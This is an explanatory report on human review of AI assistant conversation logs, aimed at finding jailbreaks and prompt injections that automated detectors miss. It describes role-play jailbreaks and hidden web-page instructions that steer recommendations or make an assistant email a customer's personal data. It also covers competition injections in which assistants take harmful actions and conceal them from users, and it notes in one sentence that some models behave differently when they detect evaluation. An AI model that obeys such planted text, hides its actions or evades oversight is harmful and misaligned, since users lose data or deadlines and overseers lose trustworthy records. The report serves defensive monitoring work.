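# Reviewing conversation logs for attacks that automated detection misses

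## Attacks, conversation logs and automated detectors

In human log review, people read stored conversations with an AI assistant to find attempts at manipulation that automatic checks missed. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. Companies use them to answer customers and search documents, and increasingly to take actions such as sending an email, changing a booking or paying a refund. The company that runs an assistant, called its operator, decides what the assistant may do, usually by placing standing instructions (the system prompt) before every conversation. The operator also relies on the model's training to make it refuse certain requests.

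Every exchange can leave a conversation log, a stored record of the system's inputs and outputs, including the documents the assistant read and the tools it used. The documents matter because in one of the two main kinds of attack, the user's own words are innocent and the malicious content is in a document.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

An attack is an attempt to make a deployed AI system do what its operator forbids, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Suppose an online furniture shop runs an assistant and tells it not to hand out discount codes. A customer asks for a code and the assistant refuses. The customer then proposes that they write a play together about a shop clerk who reads a valid code aloud, and the assistant, playing the clerk, writes out a real one. This is a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model drops its restrictions. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine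 learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists role-play as a familiar technique that exploits competing objectives. In such attacks, something the model does well, such as following a user's instructions, conflicts with its safety training.

Another customer, with no bad intentions, asks the same assistant to compare two lamps and gives it the address of a review page. Someone has hidden a line on that page, in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to recommend the second lamp, and the assistant does so. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text the model processes. It is indirect because the text came from a web page and not from the user. Emails and files can also carry such instructions. NIST notes that a third party carries out the indirect attack and that it often harms the user.

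The weakness behind the lamp example is that a language model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text, so whoever controls some of the data can try to pass it off as an instruction. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form that expects a name or an address. The furniture examples are deliberately trivial, but an attacker can use the same method to try to extract private information from a user's conversation or misdirect an assistant's tools.

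Sources define these terms differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a non-profit foundation's widely used list of security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, whereas NIST classifies it as an attack that the main user makes directly. For log reviewers, the useful distinction is where the manipulation comes from, because that determines which part of the record they have to check. They look for a jailbreak in the user's messages and for an indirect injection in everything the assistant took in from outside.

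### What a detector does

Large services have too many conversations for people to read them all, so operators use automated detectors. A detector is any automated system that scores conversations for attacks. The simplest ones look for keywords. Others measure how improbable a stretch of text is, because some machine-made attacks contain strings that no person would write. Many current detectors are language models trained or instructed to classify the user's input, the assistant's output, or both.

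Different kinds of detectors follow much the same procedure. The detector gives the conversation, or one message in it, a score, say between 0 and 1, and compares that score with a threshold chosen by the operator, say 0.8. If the score passes the threshold, the detector flags the conversation, which then goes into a queue for human review. The operator can also have the system block the reply or end the conversation immediately. If the score stays below the threshold, the conversation joins the unflagged traffic, meaning all the conversations that no detector has flagged.

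A pass means only that a conversation's score fell below the detector's threshold. A conversation that scored 0.79 and one that scored 0.01 both pass, and unless the operator stores the scores, nobody can tell them apart afterwards. If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector catches more attacks but also flags more harmless customers, which makes the review queue longer. Raising it has the opposite effect. Only a detector that separates attacks from harmless conversations perfectly would avoid this tradeoff.

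### An example in numbers

In this invented example, an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, of which 500 are attacks. The detector flags 400 of the attacks and wrongly flags 500 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless conversations | 500 | 999,000 | 999,500 |
| Total | 900 | 999,100 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

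- Prevalence is the share of conversations that are attacks: 500 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 2,000.
- Recall is the share of all attacks that the detector catches: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks: 400 of 900, or 44%.
- The rate of missed attacks, meaning attacks in the unflagged traffic, is 100 in 999,100, or about 1 in 10,000.

The detector is useful even with a precision of 44%, because it wrongly flagged only about one in 2,000 harmless conversations. Harmless conversations outnumber attacks so heavily that even this small error rate produces more false flags than true ones. Overall accuracy is useless here, because the detector classifies 99.94% of conversations correctly and a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% correctly.

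The more serious problem is that the operator can see only the flagged column of the table. Its staff can read the 900 flagged conversations, confirm that 400 are attacks, and calculate a precision of 44%, but they don't know that the detector missed 100 attacks. If it had missed 600, the flagged column would be the same, but recall would be 40% instead of 80%. The operator therefore can't determine recall from the flags alone.

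Some of the 100 missed attacks will have failed anyway because the model refused. The most worrying are silent attacks, which succeed without raising a flag or a complaint.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers test assistants and detectors before release, both with automated sets of known attacks and with specialists who try to break the system. In these tests, unlike in live traffic, the tester knows which conversations are attacks and can therefore calculate recall directly.

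These tests, though, measure recall only on the attacks the testers thought of. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to people with more time, resources or luck. It adds that an evaluation captures one moment, and the result can change when someone invents a new attack or the model's capabilities improve. Tests also don't measure how often an operator's own users attack or which attacks they prefer.

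Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give further reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Most tests before release take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs, so a model that refused in a test may comply later. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Attackers can also target the tools, servers, classifiers and users connected to a deployed model.

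More recently, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. In NIST's view, the proof supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating, though the practical case for monitoring does not depend on it. As NIST notes, an operator that reviews logs after release can identify both attempted and successful attacks. It can then act against malicious users or repair the weakness, and use what it finds in the next round of tests.

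Live traffic, unlike a test, doesn't come with correct labels. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research that describes such labels as often late, expensive or unavailable. For attacks, somebody has to produce them, and much of human log review consists of doing so.

### How far official guidance has got

There does not yet seem to be a standard for reviewing conversation logs for attacks. The fullest official survey is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026. To produce it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that deals with AI developers, held three workshops in April and May 2025 with participants from federal agencies, industry, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the material by type of monitoring and type of difficulty.

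Rao and colleagues describe what practitioners find hard. They test no methods, and they take the workshop remarks from notes rather than recordings, so their paper cannot settle which way of monitoring works best. But it is good evidence that the field is immature. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against." Others said that it is often unclear what to monitor, and that they did not know what the plan was once an anomaly was found. They also asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that useful methods may already exist in other fields under other names. This seems likely, since other fields also need to estimate how many cases an inspection misses.

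AI 800-4 includes security against attacks and misuse as one of six kinds of monitoring. The only security-specific barrier it lists concerns AI systems that behave deceptively when someone is watching them. It has no separate entry for users or documents that get past a detector. The closest is a remark, quoted from earlier research, that organizations may lack the expertise to identify attacks on their AI systems.

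Rao and colleagues also list as an open question how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that humans validate, and NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the publication, includes it among the five open questions it highlights. Human reviewers cost money and may not keep up with the speed and complexity of a live system. But an operator that relies on the detector alone won't find the attacks it misses, such as the 100 in the table above, because they leave no trace in its output. Workshop participants discussing monitoring in general also brought up the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where the data are easy to get. An operator that reads only flagged conversations is a fair example.

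On November 2, 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reported the findings of a further workshop, held that May, on how organizations should handle AI incidents. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) One finding, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, was that the usual security tools, which watch networks, devices and logins, may not capture a prompt injection. In the lamp example, a permitted user asked a permitted question and the assistant opened a public web page, so the only evidence of an attack is in the text. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine how logging practice should change for AI and may update its general guide to log management. For now, operators have to work out their own procedures.

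### Finding attacks and measuring what is missed

An operator can have people read unflagged conversations for two different purposes, and the choice affects nearly everything about how they go about it.

The first purpose is to find attacks. Each find is useful in itself, because the operator can close the gap, look for other victims and improve the detector. A reviewer with this aim should use targeted search, which means looking where attacks seem most likely and reading suspicious conversations.

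The second purpose is to measure how many attacks the detector misses, which fills in the empty cell of the table. This requires a random audit. The reviewer must choose conversations at random from the unflagged traffic, not by suspicion, so that they represent the rest. A random audit is a poor way to catch attackers. With one missed attack in about 10,000 conversations, a reviewer who reads 1,000 will most likely find none.

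Operators can easily mistake the results of a targeted search for an estimate of how many attacks they missed overall. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 suspicious conversations in a month and find 30 missed attacks. That result doesn't show whether another 70 remain or another 700. If the operator applied the reviewers' 1% rate to all of its nearly one million unflagged conversations, it would conclude that it had missed nearly 10,000 attacks, even if the true number was 100.

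## Why an attack can succeed without raising an alarm

A silent attack is one that the detector misses and nobody reports. Detectors miss attacks for several reasons, most of which follow from reasonable design choices and would remain even if the software worked exactly as intended. The people who took part in the conversation usually have no reason to complain, so they don't report it.

### Thresholds that spare ordinary users

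At a million conversations a month, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 10,000. Operators therefore have good reason to set its threshold by how many false alarms they can tolerate, and then accept whatever share of attacks it catches.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published figures on this tradeoff. Its Constitutional Classifiers are detectors meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new two-stage version. The first classifier takes little compute and scores every exchange, using the model's internal activity as it writes its answer. About 5.5% of the traffic scores high enough to go to a second classifier, a language model that takes more compute, and the system then combines the two scores. For earlier versions,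 the team chose thresholds that would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

In December 2025 the team ran the new version on real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores conversations without acting on them. The new version flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the predecessor's published rate of 0.38%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the team's own rebuild of the predecessor flagged only 0.073%.

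A low flag rate shows only that the detector inconveniences few users. To find out what the new version missed, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to red-teamers, people who try to break a system on its owner's behalf. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to find a single method that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. The team counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer. The red-teamers found one, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. Earlier testing of the rebuilt predecessor had found 13 in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand.

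One find is too few to show that the new version is harder to break. At the predecessor's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would produce between three and four finds on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. No red-teamer found a method that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the reward programme did find such methods against an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

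A vulnerability in this sense is a method that an attacker can use in many conversations. If it keeps working, every conversation in the campaign ends up in the unflagged traffic, so an operator can't use the rate per thousand attempts to predict how many attacks will be missed.

### Attacks outside the detector's categories

Suppose a customer talks the furniture shop's assistant into refunding a sofa he never returned. The Constitutional Classifiers wouldn't flag the conversation at any sensible threshold, because they detect only weapons content. Broader content rules might not catch it either, since a fraudulent refund request covers the same topics as an honest one. Whether the customer deserves the money depends on facts outside the conversation. Private data raise a similar difficulty, because a customer's address is harmful only in a message to somebody else.

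Detectors for prompt injection look for text that tries to give the assistant instructions, but they miss some attacks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors, along with two general-purpose language models that acted as judges. Each judge received the user's request and a piece of outside text, and had to answer whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. On one test set, BIPIA, a public collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions, one judge caught 69% and 61% of two kinds of attacks involving code, but only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant carried out the user's own task. The hidden line about the second lamp is similar to these injections, since it alters an answer and triggers no action. Liu's prompt asked the judges about actions, and Liu didn't try other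 wordings, so the wording may partly explain the misses.

All but one detector missed most of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. The exception, PIGuard, caught 93% of them, but its developers had trained it on other material from BIPIA. The next best caught 39%, and none of the rest caught more than 20%.

An operator that knows which attacks a detector misses can give it examples of them, but this sometimes makes the detector worse at catching other attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a detector that compares a model's internal state on a new prompt with its state on 800 harmful and 800 harmless examples. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful examples with examples from one attack family that the detector often missed. On the model Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2%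 to 100%, while average detection of eleven other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, Mistral, detection fell both for the target family, from 44% to 32%, and for the others, from 47% to 10%.

### Attacks spread over many messages or accounts

Many detectors score one message or one exchange at a time. In the furniture shop, the customer could propose the play in one message, describe the clerk in the next, and ask for the clerk's lines only after ten more messages about the scenery. Each message on its own gives such a detector little evidence of an attack.

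A detector works better when it also sees the user's earlier messages. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares the same detector with and without them. When it scored each user message alone, it missed 6.3% of the attack conversations and wrongly flagged 51.2% of the harmless ones. With the earlier messages included, it missed 4.2% and wrongly flagged 22.0%. Few operators could accept even the lower rate of false alarms, which is more than a fifth of harmless conversations.

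How a detector combines messages seems to matter at least as much as how many it processes. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) tested a detector built for whole conversations on 14,038 of them. The detector caught 92.1% of the attacks with 2.8% false alarms. A general-purpose language model given only the last four turns caught 36.2%, with 3.4% false alarms. The same model did little better when it checked the full conversation for intent, potential harm and known tactics. It caught 37.0% when two of the three checks had to agree and 47.1% when one was enough. A simplified version of the specialized detector, which simply averaged all the messages, caught 75.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to dilution, since a few telling messages have little effect on the average of a long conversation.

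Researchers at the security vendor Zscaler produced these results, and they trained and tested the detector on much the same kinds of attack. At a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, it would also wrongly flag 28,000 of every million harmless conversations. More ordinary detectors do worse. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports that two of them, tested on two sets of dialogues, caught between 54% and 68% of the attacks, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 24%.

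A detector can miss an attack even when it reads the entire conversation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports the worst result, for a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every turn and stops it once signs of harm have built up. This design works only if an attack looks more harmful with each step, and an attacker can choose steps so polite that no such signs build up. Of 6,000 monitored conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those (12.1%). It raised an alarm slightly more often in the other conversations, at 15.1%. The experiment consisted largely of attacks, many of them using such polite steps, so there is no reason to expect the same figures in ordinary traffic.

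An attacker can also start a new conversation for each step. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared several detectors on 336 scenarios, some of which were attacks of this sort. A detector that judged each conversation separately was right 96.2% of the time when it flagged something, but it found only 44.6% of the attacks. Another detector, which recorded the components of a known type of attack that the assistant had supplied in each conversation and combined them for each user, found 75.0%. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that this method requires experts to list the components of each attack in advance, and that an attacker can divide the components among several accounts.

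Linking accounts is hard to do well. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that an operator that fails to connect an attacker's accounts may miss the attack, while one that merges the histories of unrelated customers may see an attack where there is none and block them. It isn't clear how common such attacks are. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) notes that estimating their prevalence would require private production logs, which were not available for that study. Operators have these logs if they keep them.

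### Good test scores, poor detection

Developers often summarise a detector's performance on a test set with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

Suppose a detector scores every attack of a certain kind higher than 94% of harmless conversations and lower than the remaining 6%. Its AUROC on these attacks is 0.94, which looks excellent. But if the operator tolerates false alarms on only 5% of harmless conversations, the threshold lies above the scores of all these attacks, and the detector misses every attack it would have caught at 7%.

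A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks when its false-alarm rate is kept low. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internal state, on four models and twelve attack families. Average AUROC reached 0.96, but with a target of 1% false alarms, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. In one attack family on Llama-2, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 11% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

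A threshold that works on a test set may also work poorly on prompts from real users. In the same experiments, a threshold set for 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions gave one detector a false-alarm rate between 11.6% and 27.2% on real prompts, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but lowered the average detection rate on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. An operator relying on the published test would have expected both the low false-alarm rate and the high detection rate.

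Prompt injection detectors have the same weakness when the material changes. Besides BIPIA, Liu used AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated environments in which assistants call tools. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, while τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. The table shows what share of injections four of the fifteen detectors each caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

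| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

An operator that chose its detector by the BIPIA column would pick PIGuard. If its assistant's tools then returned text like AgentDojo's, PIGuard would miss about 98% of the injections. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the AgentDojo injections, but it also flagged about a fifth of the harmless tool outputs. When Liu raised the threshold to get rid of those false alarms, most of the detections disappeared too.

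The form of the training data seems to explain this. PIGuard's training set contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used a text it had seen and 55.8% of those that used a new one, so having seen the wording did not help. The Horizon-Labs detector, which was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, performed best in both simulated environments and raised almost no false alarms. A good detector for a particular assistant may therefore exist, but the operator has to test it on that assistant's material. Even then, the detection rates are upper bounds, as Liu notes, because all the attacks were ready-made and a real attacker can adapt to the detector.

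*Confidently Wrong* (2026) set each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on one source of data and kept it when the attacks changed. The detectors missed 69% to 97% of a set of indirect attacks that try to hijack the assistant. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one detector missed far more attacks when the text was program code, while its false alarms stayed low. Another kept catching attacks in code but flagged many harmless legal texts. Neither failure showed up in a single summary score, although the first lets attackers in and the second mostly annoys customers.

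### Nobody complains

An operator can't rely on users to report the attacks its detector misses. A customer who has tricked the shop's assistant into handing over a discount code has no reason to report it. The customer who asked about lamps would have a reason to report the attack in her conversation, but she doesn't know it happened because she saw a normal answer to her question.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested whether attackers can deliberately produce this second situation. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with AI developers and British and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in scenarios where an assistant used tools, wrote software or operated a computer. In each scenario, the participant controlled one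 piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, and tried to use it to make the assistant take a specific harmful action.

The organisers required concealment as well as a harmful action, so the assistant's final answer to the user had to give no clue to the injection or the action. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains an injection. The assistant marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The organisers chose harmful actions that were close to the user's task, so marking an email as read wouldn't look odd in a record of an assistant sorting emails.

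Two automated judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. One was a program that checked whether the assistant had taken the forbidden action. The other was a language model that read the assistant's last turn and scored it from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, always including concealment. The attack passed if every score exceeded 7, a threshold that the organisers based on earlier competitions and did not tune on the new data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges and two used only the language model. The remaining seven used only the program, which did not check for concealment, so some of the successes counted there may have been visible to the user.

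The participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Concealment was often difficult. The published figures suggest that about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions, and about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's, also passed the language model's criteria. The other answers failed at least one criterion, so an attentive user might have noticed something.

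The success rates don't measure how often such attacks succeed in practice. Participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the results don't show how many attacks a detector would have flagged. The competition does establish that an assistant can do harm without giving its user any sign of it. Many assistants let users inspect a list of the steps taken, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these lists too long and complex for people to check effectively.

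People discover some of the harm later. The shop's accountant may notice refunds for furniture that never came back, and the user who missed a deadline will certainly find out. Neither discovery shows which conversation was responsible, and the user will probably blame herself.

### When a missed flag does no harm

An attack that detection misses can still fail. The model may refuse, as it did in most of the competition's attempts even without filters. Another safeguard may stop it. For example, the shop's payment system could require an employee to approve every refund above a certain amount, whatever the assistant has promised.

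A jailbreak that works may also yield less than the attacker hoped for. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter a request over a longer text and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without the attacks, but only 32.3% and 49% under them. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Published counts of successful jailbreaks may therefore exaggerate the damage. Weaker answers matter less when the attacker wants something like a discount code, which works even if the attack has made the model less accurate.

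If the model in the invented example resisted nine out of ten of the 100 missed attacks, only ten would succeed, but an operator can't assume that ratio. In the experiment in *Breaking the Assumptions*, the monitor raised no alarm in 5,171 conversations, and 2,220 of them (43%) were successful jailbreaks. In the competition, no more than 8.5% of attempts succeeded against any model. The share of attacks that succeed depends heavily on the model and the attackers, and neither figure comes from ordinary customers.

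An attacker whom no detector has flagged can also try again after a failure. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. To learn which missed attacks succeeded, an operator has to read the assistant's answers and check what it did with its tools.

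## What to record and who may read it

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's chat assistant whether the wall fixings supplied with her bookcase will hold in plasterboard, and links to a hobbyist's page on the subject. The assistant correctly replies that each fixing will hold 20 kilograms. If the shop logs only the text of the chat, a reviewer would see a sensible question and a correct answer, and move on.

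Between the two messages, however, the assistant opened the page, which contained a hidden instruction for AI assistants to send the customer's order details to a particular email address. The assistant looked up her order, emailed her name, home address and telephone number as instructed, and then answered her question.

If the log also lists the email, a reviewer can see that something went wrong but not why, since the assistant might have sent it by mistake. Only the page's text contains the instruction, so the shop has to store that text as the assistant received it. If the shop stored only the web address, the attacker could delete the instruction the next day, and the reviewer would find a harmless page.

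### The contents of a useful log

| What to record | What a reviewer can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Every message, in order | Recognise an attack built up over many harmless-looking messages |
| Documents and tool results, as the assistant received them | Find an indirect injection and trace its source |
| Tool calls, with their contents and outcome | Tell a refund the assistant promised from one it paid |
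| Versions of the model, system prompt and detector | Reproduce the attack, or tell whether a later change closed the gap |
| Detector scores, including those below the threshold | Find near misses, or test what a lower threshold would have caught |
| Account and session identifiers | Connect the conversations of one campaign |
| The time of each event | Work out how long a campaign ran before anyone noticed, or match it to refund records |

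The model version and system prompt are easy to overlook when recording a conversation. Suppose a reviewer finds a jailbreak from April and tries it in June on the current assistant, which refuses. If the April log doesn't include them, she can't tell whether a later change fixed the problem or the assistant just happened to refuse this time.

Scores take up almost no space, and they are the quickest way to find conversations that only just passed. Once reviewers have found some missed attacks, the operator can use the scores to calculate how many of them a threshold of 0.7 would have caught, and how many more harmless conversations it would have flagged. The identifier can be a code that stays the same for each account, which lets a reviewer connect conversations without learning who the customer is.

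These records start out in different places. The model provider processes the prompts, the shop's own servers run the tools, and a payment company holds the refund records. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties of monitoring. If every system attaches the same conversation identifier to its records of a conversation, the shop can put them together later.

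A shop can't rely on its model provider to review its conversations for attacks. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs on companies whose software calls its models through its API. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, but OpenAI keeps them to enforce its own policies and agreements. It has little reason to look for a customer who persuaded a furniture shop's chatbot to give out a discount code.

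### How long to keep it

Some attacks become visible only when someone compares many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. For this reason, Anthropic decided in June 2026 to store all prompts and outputs of its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, for 30 days. The rule also applied to business customers whose contracts had ruled out storage.

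Thirty days can still be too short. If the shop in the invented example discovers a campaign 90 days after it began, its reviewers can read only the last 30 days, and the shop can't identify everyone who was harmed before that. If the shop kept its logs for a year, the reviewers could read the whole campaign, but a thief who broke into the log storage could copy 12 million conversations instead of one million.

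Providers often keep flagged conversations longer than other conversations. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged chats from personal accounts for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days, and OpenAI sets the same limit for ChatGPT. This is good for privacy, but it means attacks that a detector missed can disappear much sooner than those it caught. An attacker can also delete the chat himself. Both companies reserve the right to keep chats longer for security reasons, but that helps only if somebody has noticed the attack.

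One compromise is to delete the full text after a month or two and keep the scores, times, account codes and a list of tool calls for longer. When reviewers find an attack, they can search the older records for the same account or the same unusual tool call, though they can no longer read what the user wrote. These records are still personal data because the operator can trace them to a customer, so they need their own deletion date.

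### What the main providers allow

The providers publish different rules on how long they keep conversations and why a person may read them. The storage limits for Google's Gemini assistant come from Google (2025), an older version of its privacy page, but a later summary in Tom's Guide, *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*, gives the same figures.

| Service | Storage | Stated grounds for human reading |
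|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, personal accounts | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat, with exceptions | Abuse or security investigations, support, legal matters, and model improvement unless the user opts out |
| Anthropic: Claude, personal accounts | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Model training, if the user allows it |
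| Anthropic: Covered Models, business accounts | At least 30 days by default | Controlled access, for example after an automated flag |
| Google: Gemini, personal accounts | Up to 3 years for chats that a person has reviewed; up to 72 hours for others if the user turns activity saving off | Improving the service, and protecting Google, its users and the public |

Some of these rules might not permit a random audit. Anthropic's example of a reason to open a Covered Model conversation is a flag. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* allowed reviewers assessing abuse to see only flagged data. Under a rule like that, nobody would read a missed attack unless something else in the same conversation triggered the detector.

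OpenAI's permission to investigate abuse doesn't clearly cover random audits, which look for abuse that nobody yet suspects. Google's wording is the broadest. Even when a user turns activity saving off, Google (2026) still uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers." Tom's Guide reports that Microsoft also tells Copilot users they can't opt out of human review completely. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists manual analysis among the company's ways of detecting misuse, so people evidently read some conversations for security, but it is unclear how much of this reading covers unflagged conversations.

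### Traffic the provider can't read

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after the model has answered. OpenAI offers approved API customers either zero retention or modified abuse monitoring, both of which keep customer content out of its abuse logs. Microsoft also lets some customers apply for modified monitoring.

Most exceptions to zero retention depend on a flag. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep a flagged session for up to two years even under a zero-retention contract. OpenAI can impose what it calls Safety Retention on a customer, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then store and read the content its classifiers pick out. If the classifiers miss an attack, the provider has nothing to review.

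A customer with a zero-retention contract, such as a furniture shop, can still log conversations on its own servers and have its own staff read them. OpenAI makes such customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. If neither the provider nor the customer keeps a log, nobody can review the conversations.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's decision to require storage for its best models, which was unpopular with regulated businesses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its new system, Private Safety Processing, which automatically looks for patterns across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. When the system raises an alert, OpenAI receives only the category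 and severity, and its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, announced in September, that stores logs in the customer's cloud account and sends flags to the customer's own staff. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers can use some Covered Models with zero retention until the system is ready.

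Both systems can detect attacks spread over many sessions, but neither gives the provider's staff a way to look for attacks the automation missed. The customer's staff hold the logs and could do this, but neither announcement includes a request that they do.

An operator that estimates its missed attacks has to state how much traffic its reviewers couldn't access. It shouldn't assume that this traffic is safe because it comes from vetted businesses. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers.

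### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media in September 2026, drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. The contractors rated and criticised the chatbot's replies to help OpenAI improve it, for example by making it less sycophantic. Because they were reviewing answer quality rather than looking for attacks, the project can't show how well people spot attacks. It does show how hard it is to protect privacy when strangers read chats in large numbers.

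The contractors saw no usernames, and OpenAI tried to remove personal information before they read anything, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details sometimes got through. OpenAI (2025) had said its Privacy Filter could mask names, phone numbers and emails, and adapt to new types of personal information. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI warns on its own page about the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and may remove too little when it has little context.

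Constantin adds that reviewers could see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which sometimes indicated where in the world the person might live. Filtering out names does little to protect the user's identity, because a town, a job and an illness may together identify someone.

A person who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users about this, the company pointed to a help page, but only after the article was published. OpenAI now states on a help page that authorised staff and service providers may read content, and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed.

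### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log that contains information about an identifiable person, as conversation logs nearly always do. It doesn't forbid people to read these logs, but when an operator collects the data, it must tell users why it is collecting it, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long it will be kept.

An operator can't avoid giving this notice by hiding names from its reviewers. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the duty to inform people applies when their data is collected, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. The court was interpreting a parallel regulation for EU institutions, so applying the ruling to OpenAI is an inference, though a reasonable one.

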